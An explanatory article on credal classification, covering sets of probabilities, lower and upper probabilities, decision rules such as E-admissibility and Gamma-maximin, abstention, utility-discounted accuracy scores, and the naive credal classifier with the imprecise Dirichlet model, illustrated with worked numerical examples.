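# Credal classification: learning sets of probabilities and abstaining under partial ignorance

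## What a set of probabilities says that one probability cannot

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of several classes. Most modern classifiers do this by giving each class a probability. A credal classifier instead predicts a set of probability distributions over the classes, containing every distribution that is plausible given the training data. The set is wider when the data provide less information about the input. Depending on which distributions the set contains, the classifier can name one class, name several, or abstain and pass the case to someone else.

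Suppose one coin has never been tossed and nobody knows whether it is bent, while a second coin has been tossed 1,000 times and landed heads 500 times. The usual estimate for the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins. This estimate is well supported for the second coin, but for the first it reflects only the lack of a reason to favour either side. A set of probabilities shows this difference in knowledge. The untossed coin gets every value from 0 to 1, and the tossed coin gets a short interval around 0.5 (a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.53).

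The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) has a version of this example with a hundred tosses. It uses the philosopher James M. Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence, which is the direction the evidence points, and its weight, which is how much evidence there is. A single probability represents the balance but not the weight. Many people would rather bet on the tested coin, but assigning a probability of 0.5 to each coin gives them no reason to.

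Most classifiers work somewhere between the two coins, in partial ignorance: the evidence rules out some distributions and leaves many others standing.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

The doubt that remains about the tossed coin is *aleatoric* uncertainty. It comes from randomness in the outcome, so another thousand tosses would not remove it. The untossed coin adds *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which distribution is right. Tossing the coin would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an example that involves no randomness, which is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put 0.5 on each answer, as with a coin, but a dictionary would settle it.

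If a classifier has to answer at once, the source of the doubt may make no difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that Bayesians often argue this. The source matters when the classifier has another option, such as declining to answer or collecting more data, because more data can reduce only one of the two kinds of doubt.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the problem is set up. Two classes may overlap when a single feature describes each input, and the overlap then counts as aleatoric. Adding a second feature may separate the classes completely, which shows that the apparent randomness was due to missing information. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention for this reason.

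### Credal sets on a triangle

A probability distribution over K classes is a list of K non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex. For two classes, the simplex is a line from 0 to 1. For three classes, say cat, dog and fox, it is a triangle with one class at each corner. Each point in the triangle is one distribution. The cat corner represents certainty that the animal is a cat, and the centre gives each class a probability of one third. A point's probability of "cat" is its distance from the side opposite the cat corner, as a fraction of the triangle's height. Given a photograph, an ordinary classifier predicts a single point in this triangle, while a credal classifier predicts a region.

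That region is the *credal set*, a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the evidence leaves plausible. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set has no dents or holes, so every weighted average of two members is also a member. A credal set can be as small as a single point, when no epistemic uncertainty is left, or as large as the whole triangle, which represents complete ignorance.

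The *lower probability* of a class is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. The same definitions apply to groups of classes, so the upper probability of "cat" is one minus the lower probability of "not cat". The lower probabilities of the classes can add up to less than 1. For the untossed coin, heads and tails each have a lower probability of 0, which leaves a gap of 1. For the tossed coin, each has a lower probability of about 0.47, which leaves a gap of 0.06. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this gap as the degree to which the evidence is silent. With a single probability, the gap is always 0.

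The philosopher Isaac Levi developed this model of belief from the 1970s on, especially in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), and coined the term "credal set". He also required these sets to be convex. He held that someone torn between two distributions should not rule out any possible resolution of the conflict, and he counted all their weighted averages as possible resolutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes the reasons for this as not very clearly spelled out, and one of its examples shows the difficulty. Someone has heard that one of two tennis players is far better, but not which one. The chance that the first server wins is then close to either 0 or 1. A convex set that contains a value near 0 and a value near 1 must also contain 0.5, which is contrary to the evidence. This usually matters little for a classifier, because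 adding averages never changes a lower or upper probability.

Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) built a full statistical theory on sets of probabilities, and it is largely why the field is called "imprecise probability".

### Two ways to write a credal set down

Suppose three neural networks, each from its own training run, give these (invented) predictions for one photograph:

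| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Network 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Lower probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Upper probability | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The *convex-hull set* consists of all weighted averages of the three predictions. On the big triangle it is a smaller triangle with the three predictions at its corners. Finding its lower and upper probabilities looks like a search through infinitely many distributions, but the corners are enough. Any member has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that are not negative and add up to 1, and its probability for "cat" is

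0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂ + 0.3w₃.

An average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers being averaged. So the upper probability is 0.6, with all the weight on Network 1, and the lower probability is 0.3, with all the weight on Network 3. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the lower and upper probabilities of any class or group of classes are its minimum and maximum probabilities over the listed distributions.

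The *interval set* uses only the last two rows of the table. It consists of every distribution that gives "cat" between 0.3 and 0.6, "dog" between 0.3 and 0.5, and "fox" between 0.1 and 0.4. It contains the convex-hull set, since every weighted average of the three predictions stays within those bounds. It also contains distributions that are not weighted averages of the predictions, such as (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Only Network 2 gives "dog" as much as 0.5, so an average can reach 0.5 only by putting all its weight on Network 2, and then "cat" gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. In the drawing, the interval set is the small triangle extended to an extra corner at (0.3, 0.5, 0.2).

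Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, call the interval set a box and use it as a manageable outer approximation of the original credal set. The box keeps the exact bounds for every class and needs only two numbers per class, however many networks there are. But many different credal sets share the same bounds, so nobody can recover the original set from the box. With only two classes, the box and the original set are identical.

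A single extreme member can greatly widen a convex-hull set. If we add a fourth network that predicts (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), the upper probability of "fox" rises from 0.4 to 0.9, while the plain average of the predictions for "fox" rises only from 0.2 to about 0.38. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) discusses this effect of a single outlier, along with the related paradox that one more source of information can increase epistemic uncertainty. A wide set can therefore reflect conflicting evidence rather than scarce evidence, as when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about a coin, one reporting a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails.

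### Sets compared with Bayesian distributions

The better-known, Bayesian way to express doubt about a probability is to put a second-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution over distributions, on the candidates. For the untossed coin, this could be a uniform distribution over all biases from 0 to 1. For the tossed coin, a Bayesian starts from the same uniform distribution and updates it on the 1,000 results, which shrinks its standard deviation from about 0.29 to about 0.016.

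So Bayesians can tell the coins apart, but the difference disappears when they average over the biases to get one prediction. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman show, the average is 1/2 both when every bias is equally probable and when the coin is certainly fair. The difference reappears with the next toss, since a single head moves the prediction for the untossed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, but the prediction for the tossed coin only to about 0.5005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this stability as a possible Bayesian reply, but points out that it cannot justify preferring to bet on the tossed coin, since both bets have the same expected value now.

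The advantage of a set of probabilities is that it needs no weights on its members, which the evidence may not supply. A uniform distribution depends on how one describes the problem, so it is not neutral. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a cube whose side is known only to be between 0 and 2 cm. A uniform distribution over the side gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is under 1 cm. A uniform distribution over the volume, which lies between 0 and 8 cubic cm, gives a probability of 1/8 that the volume is under 1 cubic cm, even though both conditions describe the same cubes. The set of all distributions gives the range from 0 to 1 under either description. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, apply the point to machine learning, where a meaningful prior distribution over models is hard to specify and can strongly affect the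 result.

A second-order Bayesian distribution shows which members of the set are more likely, whereas a credal set doesn't distinguish a distribution at its edge from one in the middle. For example, the credal set is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 for both the uneven tennis match and a match between two unknown players. A second-order distribution could represent the difference in knowledge by being U-shaped for the uneven match and flat for the unknown players.

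Critics also ask why a set of probabilities should have a sharp boundary if a single probability is too precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain how to draw the boundary.

A more serious problem for anyone who wants to build a classifier is belief inertia: a set that starts from total ignorance cannot learn by Bayesian updating. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the prior probability of "two-headed" is the whole range from 0 to 1. Ten tosses give ten heads. A member of the set with prior probability p moves to

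p / (p + (1 − p)/1024).

This is still 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it takes every value in between, so the range after ten heads is again 0 to 1. If the prior range had been 0.1 to 0.9, the new range would be about 0.991 to 0.9999. Walley thought that one should expect useless conclusions from a completely empty prior, but that nearly empty priors can work well. A learning method based on credal sets therefore has to assume a little at the start or discard members of the set by some other rule, such as how badly they fit the data.

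The choice between a set and a distribution can be independent of the underlying model. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) builds both from the same predictions. The Bayesian representation is a uniform distribution over those predictions, and the credal representation uses an interval for each class.

### How researchers score credal sets

*Coverage* is how often the credal set contains the true distribution of labels for the input. Containing the true distribution is a stricter requirement than containing the right label, and it is harder to check because most datasets give only one label per input. Löhr and colleagues use data for which the true distributions are available.

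*Efficiency* measures how narrow the sets are and equals one minus the average width of the class intervals. In the example with three networks, the widths are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so the efficiency is about 0.73. There is a trade-off between coverage and efficiency. The whole triangle always covers the truth but has an efficiency of 0, while a single dot has an efficiency of 1 but will almost never match the true distribution exactly. Löhr and colleagues therefore call one credal predictor better than another only if it is at least as good on both scores and strictly better on one.

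The *entropy difference*, a common score of epistemic uncertainty, is the largest Shannon entropy in the credal set minus the smallest. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is. For two classes, it is 0 bits when one of them is certain and 1 bit when they are equally likely. The entropy difference is 1 bit for the untossed coin and about 0.003 bits for the tossed coin, whose interval runs from 0.47 to 0.53. Researchers usually interpret the largest entropy as the total uncertainty and the smallest as the aleatoric part, though González-García and colleagues object that the difference between them has no clear meaning of its own.

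*Out-of-distribution detection* means distinguishing inputs that resemble the training data from inputs of another kind, such as photographs of furniture given to an animal classifier. A credal set should widen on the unfamiliar inputs, so a score of its epistemic uncertainty should separate the two groups. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) measures this separation with a common metric, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

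## From a set of distributions to a label, a set of labels or no answer

A credal classifier needs a decision rule to get from its set of distributions to an answer. There are several such rules, and they can give different answers for the same set. An invented example with four classes, a, b, c and d, separates them. Its credal set is the convex hull of two distributions, which could be the predictions of two neural networks:

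| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Second distribution | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Lower probability | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Upper probability | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A correct label is worth 1 and a wrong label 0, so the expected reward for naming a class is its probability. With only one distribution, the best answer would be its most probable class, which is class a under the first distribution and class b under the second.

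### Interval dominance

Interval dominance removes a class if its upper probability is below the lower probability of some other class. The highest lower probability in the table is 0.18, for c. No class has an upper probability below that, so the rule keeps all four classes and the prediction is uninformative.

The rule is this cautious because it compares probabilities from different distributions. Class d's upper probability of 0.20 is above c's lower probability of 0.18. But d reaches 0.20 only under the first distribution, where c has 0.24. Under the second, c falls to 0.18 and d has 0.10.

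The rule takes little computation. With K classes it needs 2K numbers, the lower and upper probability of each class. For a convex-hull set, these are the smallest and largest probabilities that the listed distributions give the class. For a set defined by linear constraints, each number requires solving one linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, recommends interval dominance as a first filter, because it never removes an option that the stricter rules below would keep. It is a poor choice for decisions that unfold over several steps, since it rules out dynamic programming, the usual efficient method for such problems. Some recent language models use interval dominance to answer only when one answer dominates the others.

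### Maximality

Maximality removes a class if one other class is more probable than it under every distribution in the set. If the set is the convex hull of a list of distributions, only the listed ones need checking, because the difference between two classes' probabilities under a mixture is a weighted average of the differences under the distributions being mixed.

| Difference in probability | First distribution | Second distribution |
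|---|---|---|
| a − b | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| a − c | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| a − d | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| b − c | −0.18 | 0.40 |
| b − d | −0.14 | 0.48 |
| c − d | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Only two rows have the same sign throughout. Both a and c are always more probable than d, so the rule removes d and keeps a, b and c.

Peter Walley interprets the rule in terms of prices. If c beats d under every distribution, someone holding a bet on d should pay a small amount to swap it for a bet on c. No swap among a, b and c is clearly worth paying for.

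Maximality requires a comparison for every ordered pair of options, which is K² − K comparisons for K classes, or 12 for four. This number is manageable for a few classes but grows quickly when an answer has several parts. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022), in *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*, study inputs that can have any combination of labels. Ten labels give 1,024 possible answers and more than a million ordered pairs, so they look for ways to avoid listing the answers.

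The main objection to maximality is that it keeps c even though tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b is better. The coin toss has a 0.28 chance of naming the right class under the first distribution and 0.36 under the second, while naming c has a 0.24 and 0.18 chance. The coin toss is therefore also better under every mixture of the two distributions, but c is still maximal because neither a nor b alone beats it under both. Troffaes gives a similar example with bets on a coin. A bet that pays 2.35 whichever side lands up is maximal, but a random choice between two other bets has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever side lands up.

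### E-admissibility

A class is E-admissible if it is the most probable class, or is tied for most probable, under at least one distribution in the set. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) traces the rule to Isaac Levi.

To apply it to the example, let w be the weight on the second distribution and 1 − w the weight on the first. The four probabilities are then

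a: 0.50 − 0.36w
b: 0.06 + 0.52w
c: 0.24 − 0.06w
d: 0.20 − 0.10w.

From w = 0, a leads until w = 0.5, where it ties with b at 0.32, and b leads after that. The value for c never exceeds 0.24, which is below the leader's minimum of 0.32. So c is not the best choice under any distribution, and E-admissibility keeps only a and b.

E-admissibility removes the problem with the coin toss. Troffaes proves that no random choice between other options can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution. If an option is the best one under some distribution, a lottery over the other options can't have a higher expected reward under that distribution. If people may choose at random, maximality and E-admissibility give the same result.

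This takes more computation per class, because each class needs a linear program that searches for weights under which it is best. Checking only the listed distributions can miss options that belong in the answer. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke give an example with four distributions over four options, and leave out one option because it is best under none of the four distributions. However, an equal mixture of the first and fourth distributions gives every option a probability of 0.25. This mixture is in the convex hull, so the omitted option ties for best there and belongs in the answer when the full hull is considered.

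Carranza Alarcón and Destercke call both maximality and E-admissibility skeptical rules. If the credal set contains the true distribution, the remaining labels always include the best one. Both rules, like interval dominance, become more decisive as the set shrinks.

### Gamma-maximin

Gamma-maximin selects the class with the highest lower probability. The lower probabilities are 0.14, 0.06, 0.18 and 0.10, so it selects c, which E-admissibility excludes.

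Troffaes describes the rule as the best play in a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution that is worst for the player's choice. Here the rule chooses c, because its lowest probability is 18%, compared with 14% for a and 6% for b. The rule takes as little computation as interval dominance, with one minimum per class, and it gives a single answer unless classes tie. Researchers concerned about rare but serious errors in medical imaging and driving have combined it with a focus on the largest losses.

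*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) offers a more general argument for letting people decide cautiously. Probabilities let people act on their own preferences, which a yes-or-no prediction does not, and ranges of probabilities also let them act on their own risk aversion. But the paper adds that risk aversion makes little sense for someone who knows that the single probabilities will match the long-run frequencies. The case for the rule therefore depends on doubt about the probabilities.

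One objection to the rule is that it returns a single label even under near-total ignorance, so you can't tell from the label how much is known. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has also argued against it for decisions made in sequence. A third objection is that a lottery can improve on the rule's guarantee. Naming a with probability 0.59 and b with probability 0.41 is right 32% of the time under both distributions, compared with 18% for c. A supporter of the rule therefore has to explain why lotteries are not allowed, which may be easy when the label is a diagnosis.

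With two classes, most of these disagreements disappear. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) proves that interval dominance and maximality are equivalent in this case, and E-admissibility gives the same result. All three rules return one class if its lower probability is above one half, and both classes if the intervals contain one half. Gamma-maximin still returns only the class with the higher lower probability.

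### What changes with the interval set

Many methods use the interval set instead, which adds distributions outside the convex hull. One of these is

(0.14, 0.48, 0.18, 0.20).

This distribution satisfies all eight bounds and sums to 1. It makes d more probable than both a and c, the two classes that previously dominated d. Class b never dominated d, because b has a probability of only 0.06 under the first distribution. No class now dominates d, so maximality keeps all four classes.

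The interval set omits the fact that the probabilities of c and d rise and fall together, and maximality depends on that fact. Interval dominance and Gamma-maximin give the same answers as before, since they use only the bounds. E-admissibility still keeps just a and b here, because c and d together can't have more than 0.44, so a and b share at least 0.56 and one of them has at least 0.28. In other examples, the interval set can add classes under E-admissibility as well.

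### Adding the option of no answer

Now suppose the classifier may abstain, and that abstaining is worth 0.2 whatever the true class is. The classical approach is Chow's reject rule, which uses a single distribution. Under this rule, the classifier predicts the most probable class if that class has a probability of at least 0.2, and otherwise abstains.

Averaging the two distributions gives (0.32, 0.32, 0.21, 0.15). The best probability is 0.32, so Chow's rule answers, with a tie between a and b. Gamma-maximin compares 0.2 with the best lower probability, which is 0.18, and abstains. The other rules simply treat abstention as a fifth option:

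| Rule | Convex-hull set | Interval set | Convex-hull set, abstaining worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d, abstain |
| Maximality | a, b, c | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, abstain |
| E-admissibility | a, b | a, b | a, b |
| Gamma-maximin | c | c | abstain |

E-admissibility rules out abstention because, under every distribution in the set, some class has a probability of at least 0.32. The rule would allow abstention only if it were worth at least 0.32.

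Abstaining for a reward of 0.2 is hard to defend on expected reward alone, because rolling a fair four-sided die names the right class a quarter of the time, whatever the true distribution. Chow's rule could never abstain for this reward, since the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 0.25. Gamma-maximin abstains because it scores each label by its own worst case, and the four lower probabilities add up to only 0.48. If lotteries were allowed, the lottery between a and b would guarantee an expected reward of 0.32, and the rule would answer. Still, few patients would accept a randomly chosen diagnosis, and someone who dislikes risk may prefer a certain 0.2 to a one-in-four chance of 1.

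Chow's rule and a credal classifier can also abstain for different reasons. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) considers a very large dataset with two classes. With so much data, there is almost no epistemic uncertainty, so the credal classifier nearly always returns a single class, even when that class has a probability of, say, 0.55. If abstaining is worth 0.7, Chow's rule correctly abstains in all such cases. The paper therefore gives the credal classifier the same threshold, applied to the lower probability. The classifier then abstains whenever Chow's rule does, and also in some cases where the probability itself is uncertain.

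Averaging the models' predictions before choosing a label hides their disagreement. Nguyen (2024), in *Credal ensembling in multi-class classification*, compares two ensembles of 100 models on three classes. In one, every model predicts (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). In the other, half of the models predict (0.6, 0.4, 0) and half predict (0, 0.4, 0.6). Both ensembles average to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so Chow's rule gives the same result for both. E-admissibility returns only the second class for the ensemble whose models agree, but all three classes for the split one.

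Even so, many credal systems choose a label based on the average prediction. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents a text classifier that predicts a probability interval for each of several concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. The paper mentions Gamma-maximin and maximality as possible rules, but the classifier labels each text by the mean prediction. The system then uses the uncertainty to choose an action: collect more data if epistemic uncertainty is high, send the text to a human if aleatoric uncertainty is high, or abstain if both are high.

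### Scoring a prediction that names several classes

When a credal classifier names two classes and one of them is correct, its prediction is only partly right. *Discounted accuracy* scores a prediction that names m classes as 1/m if the true class is among them and 0 otherwise.

*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score from a betting game. The house accepts bets on single classes only and pays 1 for a correct bet. A bettor who has narrowed the options to m classes can choose one of them at random, with equal probability, and win 1/m of the time, whichever of them is the true class. Any other way of choosing gives some class a probability below 1/m, and the bettor does worse if that class is the true one. So 1/m is the highest expected payoff the bettor can guarantee, and the house may as well pay that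 amount outright.

Discounted accuracy gives a set of classes the same value as a random guess among them. A classifier that always picks one label from the credal classifier's set will therefore score higher if its choices are even slightly better than random. Zaffalon and colleagues consider discounted accuracy about the least favourable reasonable way to score a credal classifier.

One objection to discounted accuracy involves two doctors who must say whether a patient is healthy or ill. Later papers call them doctor random, who tosses a coin, and doctor vacuous, who always answers "healthy or ill". Both have an average discounted accuracy of 0.5, but doctor vacuous gets 0.5 every time, while doctor random gets 1 or 0. Anyone averse to risk should prefer doctor vacuous, who is also more honest about knowing nothing.

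Zaffalon and colleagues therefore pass the discounted accuracy x through a concave utility function, one whose slope decreases as x grows. The two usual choices are

u65(x) = 1.6x − 0.6x²
u80(x) = 2.2x − 1.2x².

Both give 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct single label. A correct answer with two classes has x = 0.5 and earns 0.65 or 0.80, hence the names. (The 2012 paper on AODE prints the two formulas with their labels swapped.)

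| Classes named, true one included | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Risk aversion under u65 and u80 is exactly a penalty on variance. The average of x² equals the squared mean plus the variance, so a classifier's average u65 is u65 of its mean discounted accuracy minus 0.6 times the variance. For u80 the penalty is 1.2 times the variance. Doctor random has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, which gives 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5 under u65 and 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.5 under u80. Doctor vacuous has the same mean but no variance, so it scores the full 0.65 or 0.80. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, describe the score as an objective part plus a part that depends on the decision-maker's aversion to risk.

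The values 0.65 and 0.80 are judgement calls. The F1 score, a standard measure in information retrieval, gives them some support, because it scores correct answers with two, three and four classes at 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40, all of which lie between u65 and u80. But the choice between u65 and u80 can change which classifier ranks first. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* compares three credal classifiers that predict where Alpine marmots dig their burrows. The classifier that names both classes least often ranks first under u65, while under u80 the one that names both most often ranks first, except when there are fewer than about 60 training examples.

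The four-class example shows the same sensitivity. The ranges below give the expected score over all distributions in the convex-hull set:

| Prediction | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (Gamma-maximin) | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.24 |
| a, b (E-admissibility) | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.47 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| a, b, c (maximality) | 0.27 to 0.30 | 0.37 to 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.54 |
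| a, b, c, d (interval dominance) | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Under discounted accuracy, the E-admissible pair has the highest worst-case and best-case scores. Under u80, its worst-case score is lower than the score for naming every class, which requires no knowledge.

With two classes, a credal classifier scores 0.65 under u65, or 0.80 under u80, whenever it names both. An ordinary classifier's average score on those cases is its accuracy there, so the credal classifier scores higher if that accuracy is below 65% under u65, or below 80% under u80. In the marmot study, an ordinary Bayesian classifier was right about 60% of the time, close to chance, on the cases where its credal counterpart named both classes, and more than 90% of the time elsewhere.

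The overall gain is often small, because such cases are rare. The AODE paper tested one credal classifier on 40 datasets. The classifier named several classes for about 6% of the inputs, and its utility was only about 1% higher than its ordinary counterpart's under u65 and 2% higher under u80. But on those 6% of inputs, the ordinary classifier was right 52% of the time, while the credal classifier named 2.3 classes on average and included the true one 90% of the time.

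Risk aversion also matters less over many predictions. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the total at the end of the day. The luck of random guesses averages out over enough trades, and the advantage of doctor vacuous over doctor random shrinks to zero under the utility functions they examine.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, write the whole family of scores as one formula. A correct answer with m classes earns

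(α + (1 − α)/m) / m.

Setting α to 1 gives discounted accuracy, 1.6 gives u65 and 2.2 gives u80. At α = 3, a pair containing the true label would score as much as the true label alone, so α must be below 3 for the score to reward precision. The formula also extends to cases where some wrong labels are less bad than others. One example is a drone that looks for diseased plants and calls an expert. If one expert covers all the diseases of a plant, a drone that predicts the wrong disease for that plant may still call the right person.

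Tran and colleagues get their label sets from a single distribution, without using a credal set at the decision stage. The method sorts the classes by probability and adds them one at a time until the expected score falls. For the average distribution in the example, the expected u65 is 0.32 for a alone, 0.42 for a and b, and 0.40 for a, b and c, so the method returns a and b, as E-admissibility does. Sorting takes most of the computing time, which grows roughly as K log K for K classes. An indeterminate prediction can therefore come from a perfectly known distribution when the score rewards hedging, so it does not prove that there is epistemic uncertainty.

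A credal set that is too wide also lowers these scores. Nguyen applied E-admissibility to random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, with 100 trees each. On a dataset of vowel sounds with 11 classes, using the convex hull of all the trees' predictions gave a u65 of about 18%, barely above the 14% for naming every class each time. Keeping only the trees closest to a central prediction, with the number of trees chosen on held-out data, raised u65 to between 86% and 92%, depending on the distance measure.

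*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) applies one measure to single distributions, label sets and credal sets, and lets the user choose the trade-off between accuracy and precision.

### The accuracy-rejection curve

Another common test measures how well an uncertainty score identifies errors, without using label sets. Researchers rank the test inputs by the score, discard the most uncertain fraction, and measure accuracy on the rest. The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots this accuracy against the fraction discarded, from none to nearly all. The area under the curve summarizes it as one number, where higher is better.

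Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten inputs right. If its two errors have the highest uncertainty scores, accuracy on the remaining inputs rises from 0.8 to 0.89 after one rejection and to 1 after two or more. The average over zero to nine rejections is about 0.97. If the errors have the lowest scores, accuracy falls as rejections increase, and the average is about 0.51. A score unrelated to the errors gives an average of about 0.8.

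The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. It covers every rejection rate, so drawing it doesn't require assigning a value to abstention. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but someone who wants to use a classifier still has to choose a point on the curve.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods. They ranked the inputs by total uncertainty (aleatoric and epistemic combined). A single ordinary network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it included both credal sets and second-order distributions, which suggests that how the underlying ensemble is built matters more for this test than the choice between the two.

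## The naive credal classifier: learning from few or missing data

The credal sets in the examples so far came from invented predictions. The naive credal classifier, which dates from around 2000, builds its sets by counting training examples.

The naive credal classifier extends naive Bayes, a simple classifier that gives each class a score. The score starts as the class's share of the training examples. For each feature, it is then multiplied by the share of that class's examples that have the same value as the new input. Dividing the scores by their sum turns them into probabilities. The method is called naive because it assumes the features are independent within a class, for example that a fever makes a cough neither more nor less likely among flu patients. This assumption is rarely true, and *Classification with Imprecise Probability* (de Campos, Antonucci and Corani, 2010) points out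 that it makes naive Bayes overconfident, often giving the top class a probability close to 1. Naive Bayes still tends to rank the right class first, especially on small and medium-sized datasets.

Here is an invented record of 12 patients:

| | Flu | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8 | 4 |
| With a fever | 4 | 1 |
| With a cough | 2 | 1 |

A new patient has a fever and a cough. The score for flu is 8/12 × 4/8 × 2/8 = 0.083, and the score for a cold is 4/12 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.021. Naive Bayes therefore gives flu a probability of 80%. But the score for a cold depends on only one patient with a fever and one with a cough, so a couple of extra patients could change it a lot.

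### The imprecise Dirichlet model

A Bayesian usually deals with small counts by adding some hypothetical observations to the real ones. A Dirichlet prior, the standard prior for proportions, works this way. It has a strength s, the number of hypothetical observations, and it assigns a share t of them to each class. If n of N real observations belong to a class, the estimated probability of the class is

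(n + st) / (N + s).

The common choice is to add one hypothetical observation per class. The estimates then depend on how one lists the classes, even though the choice looks neutral. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, uses Peter Walley's example of a bag of marbles from which someone has drawn blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. From these same draws, the estimate for red is 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 2/10 if they are "blue", "green", "red" and "other".

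Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) fixes s but allows every way of sharing out the hypothetical observations. The lower probability of a class comes from giving it none of them, and the upper probability from giving it all of them:

lower: n / (N + s)
upper: (n + s) / (N + s).

With s = 2, the probability of red runs from 1/8 to 3/8, however one lists the other colours.

For two classes with counts of 3 and 1, the intervals are 0.50 to 0.83 and 0.17 to 0.50. For counts of 300 and 100, they are 0.746 to 0.751 and 0.249 to 0.254. The width is always s/(N + s), so it depends only on the amount of data.

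One class dominates another if it is more probable under every prior in the set. The hardest case is the prior that gives all s hypothetical observations to the rival, so a class with count n₁ dominates a class with count n₂ only if

n₁ > n₂ + s.

To rule out another class, one class's count has to exceed the other's by more than s. With s = 2, counts of 3 and 1 leave both classes possible, while counts of 4 and 1 rule out the second. The required lead doesn't grow with the dataset, so 50,003 against 50,000 is also enough, although the two classes are then almost equally likely.

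### Ignorance that still allows learning

Before any data arrive, the model gives every class a probability range from 0 to 1, but it can still learn from data. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) explains why. The model's priors express complete ignorance about the next observation but not about the underlying proportions, because they all have the same modest strength s, which enough real observations can outweigh. A set expressing complete ignorance about the proportions would also contain priors equivalent to any number of hypothetical observations, however large. Bayesian updating could not learn from such a set because no dataset could outweigh all its priors. Bernard shows that this model also becomes unable to learn as s grows without limit.

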